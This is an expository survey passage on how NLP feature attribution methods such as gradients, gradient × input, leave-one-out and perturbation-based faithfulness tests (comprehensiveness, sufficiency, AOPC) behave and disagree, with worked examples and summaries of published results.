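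*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) suggests that methods may also disagree because of a systematic preference for particular words or positions. It compares six methods on two BERT-based classifiers and argues that such biases can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed. If a method favours a position regardless of the word there, more samples will not remove the bias, and the result is hard to describe as a sensible answer to a different question. But the model itself may also rely too heavily on a position, so a biased ranking does not prove that the method is biased.

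*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a procedure for investigating a disagreement. Researchers should first confirm that both methods explain the same output in the same units, such as words or tokens. They should then compare the baselines and value functions, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. They should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches.

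The procedure would detect the instability of Kernel SHAP, but it could miss the errors of Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP, because either can converge to the wrong values even in a larger run. These two methods have to be compared with the exact Shapley values. Calculating those for a ten-token sentence takes 1,024 model runs, fewer than the 2,000 samples that Yang and colleagues used in one of their lower-compute settings. Comparing the estimators with exact values on short sentences would show how much of their disagreement is error, at least for sentences of that length.

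## What does a gradient say about a word's importance?

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating gradients, returns the exact derivative, up to rounding, whereas Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP can misestimate the quantity they are meant to estimate. But the derivative may not measure a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter described gradient and leave-one-out scores as "well-grounded", but *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) classes the criteria from the attention debate, including those of Jain and Wallace, as "proxy metrics" whose correctness is unclear.

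### From a slope to a word

The gradient at a word's embedding is a list of slopes, one for each dimension. Suppose the embedding moves a very small distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $u$, a vector of length 1, while all the other embeddings stay where they are. The output then changes by

$$f(e_i + \varepsilon u) - f(e_i) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, u^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} f$$

and the relative error vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, unless the slope in that direction is itself zero. The norm of the gradient is the steepest of these slopes. It gives the rate at which the output rises when the embedding moves in the most effective direction. This is a fact about the model at one point, and it takes several further assumptions to get from there to "this word mattered".

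One assumption is that the slope stays roughly the same over a larger distance. Deleting or replacing a word moves its embedding a long way, and the slope may change along the way, because of saturation or for other reasons. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey that discusses gradient scores for a network's internal neurons, warns that such scores are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them and cannot directly provide causal explanations.

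Using the gradient this way also assumes that moving a word's embedding produces a meaningful input. For the SST film reviews, Jain and Wallace used a vocabulary of 16,175 words, each a single point in a space of 300 dimensions. Almost every point in that space corresponds to no word. The linear estimate of how the output changes when one word replaces another is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings. If a word's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0, 3), the estimated change is 3 for a replacement at (1, 1) and 0 for one at (2, 0). If the vocabulary contains words like the one at (2, 0) but none like the one at (1, 1), the model is highly sensitive to a change that a writer could not make by replacing the word.

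### Reducing the gradient to one number

The same gradient can give a word a high or a low importance score, depending on how researchers reduce it to one number. The table compares two hypothetical words.

| Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Mean of the slopes | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first word ranks higher by gradient norm and lower by gradient × input. Its gradient is perpendicular to its embedding, so making the embedding slightly longer or shorter barely changes the output, but moving it in the direction of the gradient changes the output a lot.

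Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show the difference on a real sentence by explaining one prediction of a sentiment model with the mean of the slopes, two kinds of norm, gradient × input, LIME and attention weights. All of them marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only gradient × input and LIME showed a negative contribution. A norm can't be negative, and the sign of the mean depends on an arbitrary choice. If a network stored the second dimension of every embedding with the opposite sign, and its next layer reversed the change, its predictions, the norm and gradient × input would stay the same, but the mean for the first word in the table would become −1.5.

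Gradient × input also depends on an arbitrary choice of where to put zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify images of handwritten digits identically, but one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient produces identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient × input does not. In a text model, adding (0, 1) to every embedding and subtracting it again in the next layer would leave all predictions unchanged but raise the first word's gradient × input score from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients also produces different heatmaps for the two image networks when its baseline is zero, but identical ones when the baseline is a black image, because the values for black shift along with the other pixel values.

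A word's score also depends on the choice of output. Consider a classifier with a single logit $z$ and a sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, that turns the logit into a probability. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only about 0.007 at a logit of 5. Suppose one word supplies the whole logit of 5 and the logit is linear in the word's embedding. Gradient × input gives the word a score of 5 when applied to the logit, which is exactly right, but only 0.03 when applied to the probability, although removing the word would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.5.

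Within one text, however, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every word, so gradients of the probability and the logit rank the words identically. Jain and Wallace used a sigmoid in their binary classifiers, so their rank correlations for those classifiers would have been the same with logits. The factor does matter when comparing a word's scores across texts, because the same effect on the logit gives a probability gradient about 38 times larger at a logit of 0 than at a logit of 5.

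### What Jain and Wallace measured

The indicator that Jain and Wallace differentiated is a one-hot vector, a long row of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to the word. Let $x_{tw}$ be the entry for vocabulary word $w$ at position $t$ of the text, and $E_w$ the embedding of that word. The model forms the embedding at position $t$ as a sum in which only one term is not zero:

$$e_t = \sum_w x_{tw} E_w$$

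The chain rule then gives the derivative of the output $y$ with respect to any entry:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{tw}} = E_w^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t} y$$

For the word that is actually in the text, $E_w$ is $e_t$, so the derivative is gradient × input. Jain and Wallace retained only that entry and took its absolute value:

$$g_t = \bigl|\, e_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t} y \,\bigr|$$

Jain and Wallace explained the gradient score as how much the output changes "as we perturb particular inputs (words) by a small amount". But a word is either present or absent. Raising its one-hot entry from 1 to 1.01 makes the embedding 1% longer, and the result normally isn't any word's embedding. Their formula discards the derivatives for absent words, which would have come closer to describing a real edit. Subtracting the current word's derivative from another word's gives a linear estimate of how the output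 would change if the other word replaced it.

Jain and Wallace's correlations depend on how they reduce each word's gradient to a single score. A word with the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient (0, 3) gets a score of zero because the dot product of the two is zero, so a high attention weight on that word counts as disagreement. If the score were the gradient's norm, which is 3, the same weight might count as agreement. Their results concern one reduction of the gradient, though readers often cite them as results about gradients in general.

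### Gradients of logits

When a model has several logits and a softmax, the gradient of a single logit has a more serious problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit $z_k$. The new probabilities are

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{e^{z_k + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_k}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

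The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input. But the gradient of each logit is now $\nabla z_k + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, we can choose it to give any one logit any gradient at a given input.

The table gives hypothetical gradient × input scores for two words before and after adding a function $g$ that raises the score of "film" by 5 and doesn't change the score of "lovely".

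| Output | lovely | film |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" logit, original model | 2 | 0.2 |
| "Negative" logit, original model | −1 | 0.1 |
| "Positive" logit, altered model | 2 | 5.2 |
| "Negative" logit, altered model | −1 | 5.1 |
| Difference between the logits, either model | 3 | 0.1 |

In the altered model, the gradient of the "positive" logit makes "film" look more than twice as important as "lovely", although "film" hardly affects the choice between the classes. The alteration doesn't change the gradients of the probabilities, the loss (which training minimizes) or the difference between two logits, because each of these is still the same function of the input.

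A score that includes $g$ accurately describes part of the network's calculation, but that part has no influence on the result because $g$ cancels before the model reaches a prediction. This is true even if faithfulness concerns a particular network, and two networks with the same predictions may reason differently, as Lyu and colleagues argue. The problem can arise without anyone tampering with the model, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not constrain whatever the logits have in common. The proof does not show how large this common part is in ordinary text classifiers.

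The problem also affects methods other than gradients. Adding $g$ would change the leave-one-out score for a single logit by the difference between $g$ for the full text and $g$ for the shortened text. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) extends the argument to methods such as DeepLIFT and demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classification network. In the altered network, heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of the class, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

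This criticism does not apply to Jain and Wallace's gradients, because they differentiated the model's final output rather than a logit. A sigmoid classifier also has only one logit, so adding anything to it changes the prediction.

Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they are so unconstrained. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of the data. They treat $e^{z_k}$, suitably scaled, as the probability density of inputs from class $k$, so the logit gradient points in the direction that makes an input more typical of that class. They trained versions of an image classifier that brought this implicit density closer to the real data or pushed it further away. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured the drop in accuracy. Gradients identified unimportant pixels best in the model whose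 density was closer to the data, less well in the ordinary model, and worst in the model whose density was further away.

The closer model's gradients even worked better as explanations of the ordinary model than that model's own gradients did. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis, but it also means that a heatmap can do well on such a test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

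A loss gradient can be an unreliable measure of a word's importance. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Two models can therefore have nearly identical outputs and very different gradients. Also, when a model is very confident in the correct answer, the loss gradient is close to zero, so a little noise from training can dominate it.

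### What happens when low-scoring words go

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested gradient scores with input reduction, which removes the word with the lowest gradient × input score, recalculates the scores for the shorter text, and repeats this while the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest possible result, they also used a search that tries several low-scoring words at each step. They reduced questions about a passage (SQuAD), the second sentence of each SNLI pair, and questions about images (VQA).

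Removing low-scoring words left an average of 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. These words should justify the prediction if the removed words are unimportant, but they were usually nonsense. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The table shows how crowdworkers did on 200 examples per task, all of which the model answered correctly both before and after reduction. The last column shows how often workers preferred the reduced text to one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

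| Task | Human accuracy, full text (%) | Human accuracy, reduced text (%) | Preferred to random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The remaining words looked almost random to people. But human judgements measure plausibility, and the gradient scores may still have been faithful to the model. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score and was removed first. Without it, readers could not tell which team the question was about, yet the model's confidence barely changed. The low score correctly showed that the model did not need the word. Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the attribution method, arguing that networks are overconfident on texts unlike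 their training data.

They tested this explanation by training the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions did not fall. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and human performance on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The same training with randomly shortened texts did not help, so overconfidence seems to explain at least part of the strange behaviour.

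Their other explanation raises more doubt about the scores themselves. The words that survived reduction were often not the ones with high scores in the original text, because the ranking changed as words were removed. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one low-scoring word was removed. That example used leave-one-out, so the instability is not limited to gradients. Feng and colleagues conclude that a heatmap wrongly suggests that the model computes a weighted sum of words, unless it actually does. Scores for one text may reveal little about how the model treats the same text with one word removed. Jain and Wallace cited this study when they cautioned that gradients can be hard to interpret.

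### Sensitivity to what is not there

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that inputs with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. They used only images and synthetic data. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size and made two new datasets, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. They then trained a new model on each dataset and compared the models' accuracy. If the assumption holds, the model trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

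The ranking did better for simple networks on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, it was often no better than a random ranking. For larger networks on two collections of photographs, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked when the new datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. Gradients of the loss gave similar results, so the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret found in the logits can't be the whole explanation. Networks with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes designed to fool it, satisfied the assumption much better.

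Retraining measures what a new model can learn from the pixels, but the original model may have relied on different ones. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset in which they knew the relevant part of each image. Every image had two blocks, one above the other. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a pattern that was the same for both classes. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions, but their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

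Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradients for one image also mark places where the relevant feature appears in other images. They proved it can happen in a simplified setting, for a classifier with one very wide hidden layer. In their smallest example, an input has ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the class. A trained network's gradients were equally large at all five positions where the signal could appear.

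These gradients do measure the network's sensitivity, since writing a number into one of the empty positions probably would change the output. They mislead only if a reader takes them to show what the network used in this input. Gradient × input would avoid that mistake here, because multiplying by zero removes the empty positions and leaves only the signal.

Similar leakage could happen in text. A sentiment classifier trained on reviews where the decisive adjective can appear anywhere may have a large gradient at "film" because an "awful" in that position would matter. Gradient × input would not necessarily remove this score, since the embedding of "film" is not zero. This evidence doesn't settle whether leakage is common in language models, because a word carries far more information than a pixel.

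### The case for gradients

In a linear model, gradient × input measures each word's contribution exactly. If the output is a constant plus the sum of $w^{\top} e_i$ over the words, the score of word $i$ is $w^{\top} e_i$, which is the amount the output loses when $e_i$ is set to zero. But the plain gradient is the same vector $w$ at every word, so its norm gives every word the same score, even though the words contribute different amounts.

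Gradients also do better than attention in some comparisons. Bibal and colleagues report an experiment by Serrano and Smith in which removing the features that gradients ranked highest changed a model's decision more often than removing those that attention ranked highest. Lopardo and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer gradients, based on a classifier with a single attention layer. The classifier multiplies each token's vector by its attention weight and then by the weights of a final linear layer. Unlike the attention weight alone, gradients take into account the token's vector and the final layer, which determine whether the token counts for or against the class.

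The evidence from image models is mixed. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the plain gradient passes basic checks that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients fail, such as whether the heatmap changes when researchers randomize the model's weights. But a retraining study in the same summary found plain gradients no better than random rankings, and gradient × input still has the advantage of a sign.

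The most practical argument for gradients is that they take less computation than leave-one-out, which runs the model once more for every word. The hospital notes in Jain and Wallace's anemia dataset average 2,188 tokens. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text. Feng and colleagues used gradient × input as a quick approximation to leave-one-out and report that it selected the same words for removal. That supports using gradients to find candidate words in a long text, since a few more runs are enough to check the effect of removing them.

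## Can changing the input show which method is right?

Removing a few high-scoring words to see what happens is an informal perturbation test. A formal test removes or replaces words in order of their attribution scores, measures how much the model's output changes, and grades the attribution method by the result. If the scores are faithful, changing the highest-scoring words should change the output a lot. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that most quantitative evaluations of attribution methods work this way. These tests seem to avoid the need for a ground-truth explanation because they compare the scores with the model's behaviour instead of with another method's scores.

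### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common measures in 2020. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$, and $T_k$ the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comp}_k = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{suff}_k = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-k tokens are removed, so higher values are better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so lower values are better.

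The earlier example of "superb", "wonderful" and "film" shows how the measures work, with the output in place of a probability. The output is 1.2 for all three words, 1 for one or both adjectives without "film", and 0.2 for "film" alone. Leave-one-out ranks "film" first, while Shapley values put the two adjectives first. With ties broken by word order, the results are:

| Method | Top-k tokens | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
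|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, k = 1 | film | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values, k = 1 | superb | 0 | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-out, k = 2 | film, superb | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shapley values, k = 2 | superb, wonderful | 1.0 | 0.2 |

At k = 1 word, leave-one-out has better comprehensiveness and Shapley values have better sufficiency. At k = 2, both rankings reverse. Averaged over the two values of k, Shapley values do better on both measures, because removing two words at once reveals redundancy that leave-one-out does not detect.

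The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drop in probability over $N$ texts:

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\,p(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i) - p(\hat{y}_i\mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\Bigr]$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is text $i$ after the researcher has modified its top k% of words. Many researchers average over several values of k, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. A related measure is the area under the curve of probability against the number of modified words, which is smaller when the probability falls faster.

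### A test that is itself an attribution method

If k covers a single word and the modification is deletion, the AOPC formula for one text gives $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, the leave-one-out score. No method can score higher than leave-one-out on this test, because leave-one-out picks the word with the largest drop by definition. Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test measures the similarity between two attribution methods, not faithfulness. The test has the same flaw as grading attention by its correlation with gradients.

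With more than one word the test no longer coincides with leave-one-out. Ju and colleagues argue that it is still an attribution method, one that scores groups of words, and that its verdict depends mainly on how the researcher modifies them. They demonstrated this on SST-2 with a BERT model that was right on 86.4% of sentences. They compared three methods:

- leave-one-out, which deletes a word;
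- Marg, which averages the output over the words that BERT considers likely in that position;
- HEDGE, which splits the sentence into ever smaller spans and scores a span by replacing all the other words with padding tokens.

The experiment modified 20% of the words in each sentence. The first two columns show the results of changing the words with the highest attribution scores. The last column shows the results of padding the words with the lowest scores, which should leave the prediction intact if the method is good. Higher values are better in all three columns.

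| Method | AOPC, top words deleted | AOPC, top words replaced | AOPC, unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best when the input is modified in a way that resembles the method's own procedure. The same three methods score best by area under the curve, so the choice of summary statistic made no difference here.

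The clearest evidence is that leave-one-out and Marg switched order when Ju and colleagues replaced the top words instead of deleting them, with nothing else changed. But Marg's lead under replacement is only 0.013, and they report no margin of error. HEDGE came last whether they deleted or replaced the top words, and came first only when they changed which words they modified. Its win therefore reflects both the use of padding and the difference between finding words the model needs and finding words it can do without.

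### Texts unlike the training data

Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that texts with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues had objected that a fall in performance could then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. For one trained model, they write, there is "no ambiguity" about the cause of the drop, since replacing the words changed the prediction. They argue that asking what would have happened if the shortened text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

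Hase and colleagues argue that readers expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, the model's output also depends on its random initial weights and on settings the developer chose, so the scores don't mean what readers take them to mean. Hase and colleagues call this problem social misalignment, a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

One example is a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. A word's score is the drop in predicted probability when the mask token replaces it. The input is then the mask token alone, which never occurs in training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The score for "superb" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second,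 even though both learned the same thing about the word.

An attribution method may score well on a test partly because masking its top words produces inputs on which the model behaves erratically. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, zeroing their embeddings, inserting a mask token, averaging over possible replacements, and excluding them from the attention mechanism. Some produced inputs closer to the model's training data than others did, but training the model on masked text reduced the mismatch much more.

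If the best explanation is by definition the set of tokens with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness, a computer can search for that set directly. "The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations" compared search methods with LIME and Integrated Gradients on six text classification datasets, giving every method the same amount of computation. Only Parallel Local Search, which the paper introduced, consistently beat random search. Its lead over the second-best method was as large as 17 points for comprehensiveness.

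Given this result, someone who accepts the test as a definition of faithfulness should prefer the search to every standard attribution method, while someone who regards the test as a rough proxy will see the search as an algorithm that is good at optimizing that proxy. The experiment can't show which view is right, because the search and the test use the same measure.

### Three repairs

**Soft perturbation.** An ordinary perturbation test treats all the top-k tokens alike. If two methods both select "like" and "movie" but disagree about which matters more, they get the same grade. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove part of every token instead. They multiply each number in a token's embedding by a random 0 or 1:

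$$e_i' = e_i \odot m_i, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

For sufficiency, $q_i$ is the token's score $a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its embedding. For comprehensiveness, $q_i$ is $1 - a_i$, so the same token loses about 80%. The metrics also divide the change in probability by the change that occurs when every embedding is set to zero. If the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.7 after the perturbation and 0.5 with every embedding set to zero, the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

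Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity, a criterion from Chan and colleagues, to find out whether the soft measures are better. Diagnosticity is the share of cases in which a measure gives a better result for the scores of a real attribution method than for random scores. They tested attention weights, attention multiplied by its gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on four datasets.

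| Measure | Diagnosticity, ordinary version | Diagnosticity, soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions are clearly better by this criterion, but the absolute figures are poor. Choosing at random would give 0.5 if there were no ties. The formulas turn every rise in probability into a zero, which makes ties possible, and ties may account for some of the low values. Even so, the ordinary measures rated a real attribution above random numbers in well under half of the cases. Either the measures are weak or the attributions are often no more faithful than random scores. Diagnosticity cannot distinguish the two, because it rests on the assumption that real attributions are better.

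The two versions also rank the methods differently. DeepLIFT beat random scores more often than any other method under soft comprehensiveness (0.561), but had the second-lowest figure under ordinary comprehensiveness (0.372).

Soft perturbation may not make the inputs more similar to those the model was trained on. Zhao and Aletras describe it as a special case of dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes parts of a network's vectors. A model trained with dropout on its embeddings has processed mild versions of these inputs, but an embedding with 80% of its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word.

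**Normalised AOPC.** A raw AOPC is hard to interpret because the highest possible value differs between models and texts. Edin and colleagues (2025) proposed a normalised AOPC, which places a score on a scale from the worst to the best result any ranking of the words could achieve. For "superb", "wonderful" and "film", the average drop after removing one, two and three words is 0.47 for the worst order and 0.73 for the best. Leave-one-out's order gives 0.53, a quarter of the way up the scale, while the order from Shapley values gives 0.73.

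Normalisation makes scores from different models easier to compare. For a single text and model, however, it rescales every method's score in the same way, so it can't change which method scores best. It also doesn't settle whether to delete, replace or pad the words, and Ju's results depended on that choice.

Soft perturbation introduced its own bias, favoring methods that give higher scores overall in the sufficiency test. If one method gives every word a score of 0.8 and another gives every word 0.2, the first retains four times as much text and will tend to do better, although neither ranks any word above another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this effect in a version of the test for models that generate text. That version zeroes whole embeddings at random, with probabilities set by the scores,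 and compares the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary before and after.

On IMDb reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while the best established method in the comparison, Integrated Gradients, got 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their mean equals a target $\pi$:

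$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, with $\alpha = 1/2$, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.5, which raises their mean from 0.53 to 0.70 and keeps their order the same. Every method then retains the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They acknowledge that the perturbed embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

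### Do recent evaluations agree on a winner?

Huang and Chan tested seven existing methods and their own, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. One of the seven, Value Zeroing, measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation. They used the corrected soft measures, a deletion test that removes the top-ranked tokens first, and an insertion test that adds them first. The deletion and insertion tests both record how often the predicted class changes. The table shows which method had the best average across datasets.

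| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Value Zeroing | Attention weights |
| Insertion | DeepLIFT | Plain gradient |
| Soft comprehensiveness, equal retained information | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM |
| Soft sufficiency, equal retained information | No clear winner | No clear winner |

Grad-ELLM won one test on both models but came seventh out of eight on the insertion test. Huang and Chan attribute the low ranking to its dense scores, in which a little noise can easily swap the order of two words. They also tuned the number of network layers that Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, using the same soft measures as the test it won. Most of the other methods ran with default settings, so Grad-ELLM had an advantage on that test.

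Huang and Chan effectively make Ju's point themselves when they discuss the deletion test. They note that if the test measures the change in probability, Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing.

Random scores again did surprisingly well, matching or beating three of the eight methods on soft comprehensiveness on each of the two models. The methods did better than random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the models need the surrounding text or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

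With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, attention weights came first on soft sufficiency and a close second on soft comprehensiveness, scoring 0.416 to Grad-ELLM's 0.420. Judged by this test alone, attention would be among the most faithful explanations of a large model.

A further experiment reused the attention weights from the original text, so perturbing the text could not change the model's attention. Grad-ELLM then no longer had a clear lead in comprehensiveness. Keeping attention fixed makes the test narrower, as it did when Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed while taking gradients.

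Other recent papers reach different results, each ranking its own method first. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports that its method consistently outperforms the others, but the paper measures faithfulness with the soft measures for generative models that Huang and Chan criticise. In its separate test of whether the scores fall on the passage containing the answer, second place goes to ReAGent, which replaces words with plausible alternatives from another language model. Huang and Chan placed ReAGent last or close to last on most of their tests, though they ran it with reduced settings to save computation.

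*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* tests six small models on seven prompts and ranks its own score first or close to first in most cases. The score compares the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token could be anything in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each alternative fits. The paper's deletion test replaces tokens instead of removing them, and the results are summarized with the normalised AOPC. The score's strong results resemble Marg's success under replacement. Seven prompts are too few to support a general ranking.

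Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, report the most one-sided result. Their method, CAGE, adds to any existing attribution method the influence that passes through words the model has already generated. To test this, they replaced sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of each sentence's attribution score, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved on the underlying method in all 80 comparisons in the main experiments.

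One of those underlying methods also replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, so it closely resembles the test. This can't explain why CAGE helps, because each comparison uses the same underlying method with and without CAGE, but it matters when comparing the underlying methods with one another. On a set of multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, the three methods that perturb sentences reached areas of 0.31 to 0.32 with CAGE, and the two that use Integrated Gradients reached 0.41 to 0.42 (lower is better). One of the three, ReAGent, fills the gaps with plausible text instead of end-of-sequence tokens, so the advantage seems to come from perturbation in general and not just from the matching token.

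*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the embeddings of the selected tokens to zero and measures the probability of the correct next token. These papers use different replacements and measures, and they compare different sets of methods. They do not all rank the same method first, and the present evidence gives no reason to expect that they would.

### Similar sentences, different scores

The paraphrase test changes a few words of the input without changing its meaning or the predicted label. The attribution should then stay much the same. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues searched for paraphrases that would change the attributions from Integrated Gradients and LIME. According to Ju and colleagues, changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation with the original scores by over 20%, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that both methods are fragile.

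Ju and colleagues reply that the scores may have changed because the model's reasoning changed. Language models are sensitive to small edits that people hardly notice, and an unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. On a two-class task, even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. If the reasoning did change, a faithful method should give different scores, and it would do worse on the test as a result.

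To show that this can happen, they needed a model whose reliance on particular words is visible without an attribution method. They built a two-stage model in which an extractor selects 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence and a classifier sees only those words. The model classified 85.6% of sentences correctly. They then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that changed the extractor's selection as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. When comparing selections, they counted a synonym as the same word as the original.

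| Share of words replaced | Average overlap between selections (F1) | Sentences with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

In half the sentences at the higher setting, the classifier reached the same label from an entirely different set of words. The effect was smaller on MNLI, where the model selected 40% of the words and the average overlap was 0.37 to 0.52.

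The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can change even when the meaning and the label stay the same. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models. Ju and colleagues searched for the worst paraphrases, and an extractor that must pick a handful of words may change which words it relies on more readily than a model that reads the whole sentence. For a normal BERT model, an unstable attribution could still come from the method, the model or both.

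Ju and colleagues suggest making the test fairer by using models trained to resist such edits and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Running a method twice on the same text and model, as Yang and colleagues did with Kernel SHAP, is simpler and avoids the problem, because any difference between the results must come from the method.

### The case for perturbation tests

Hase and colleagues criticize perturbation tests but also give the best defence of them. The effect of a specified deletion is a measurable fact about the trained model. If deleting the top fifth of the words lowers the probability by 0.54 on average for one method and by 0.47 for another, the first method is better at finding words whose deletion has a large effect. This is true even if the shortened sentences do not resemble the training data.

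As with gradients, going from such a fact to a claim about importance takes a further step, but some users of deletion tests don't need to take it. Someone who wants to shorten a long prompt without changing the answer needs to know what happens when particular sentences are removed. The model will receive exactly this shortened prompt, so any effect of its unfamiliarity is part of what the user wants to measure. Ju's objection doesn't count against this use either, because the standard hidden in the test is the one the user cares about.

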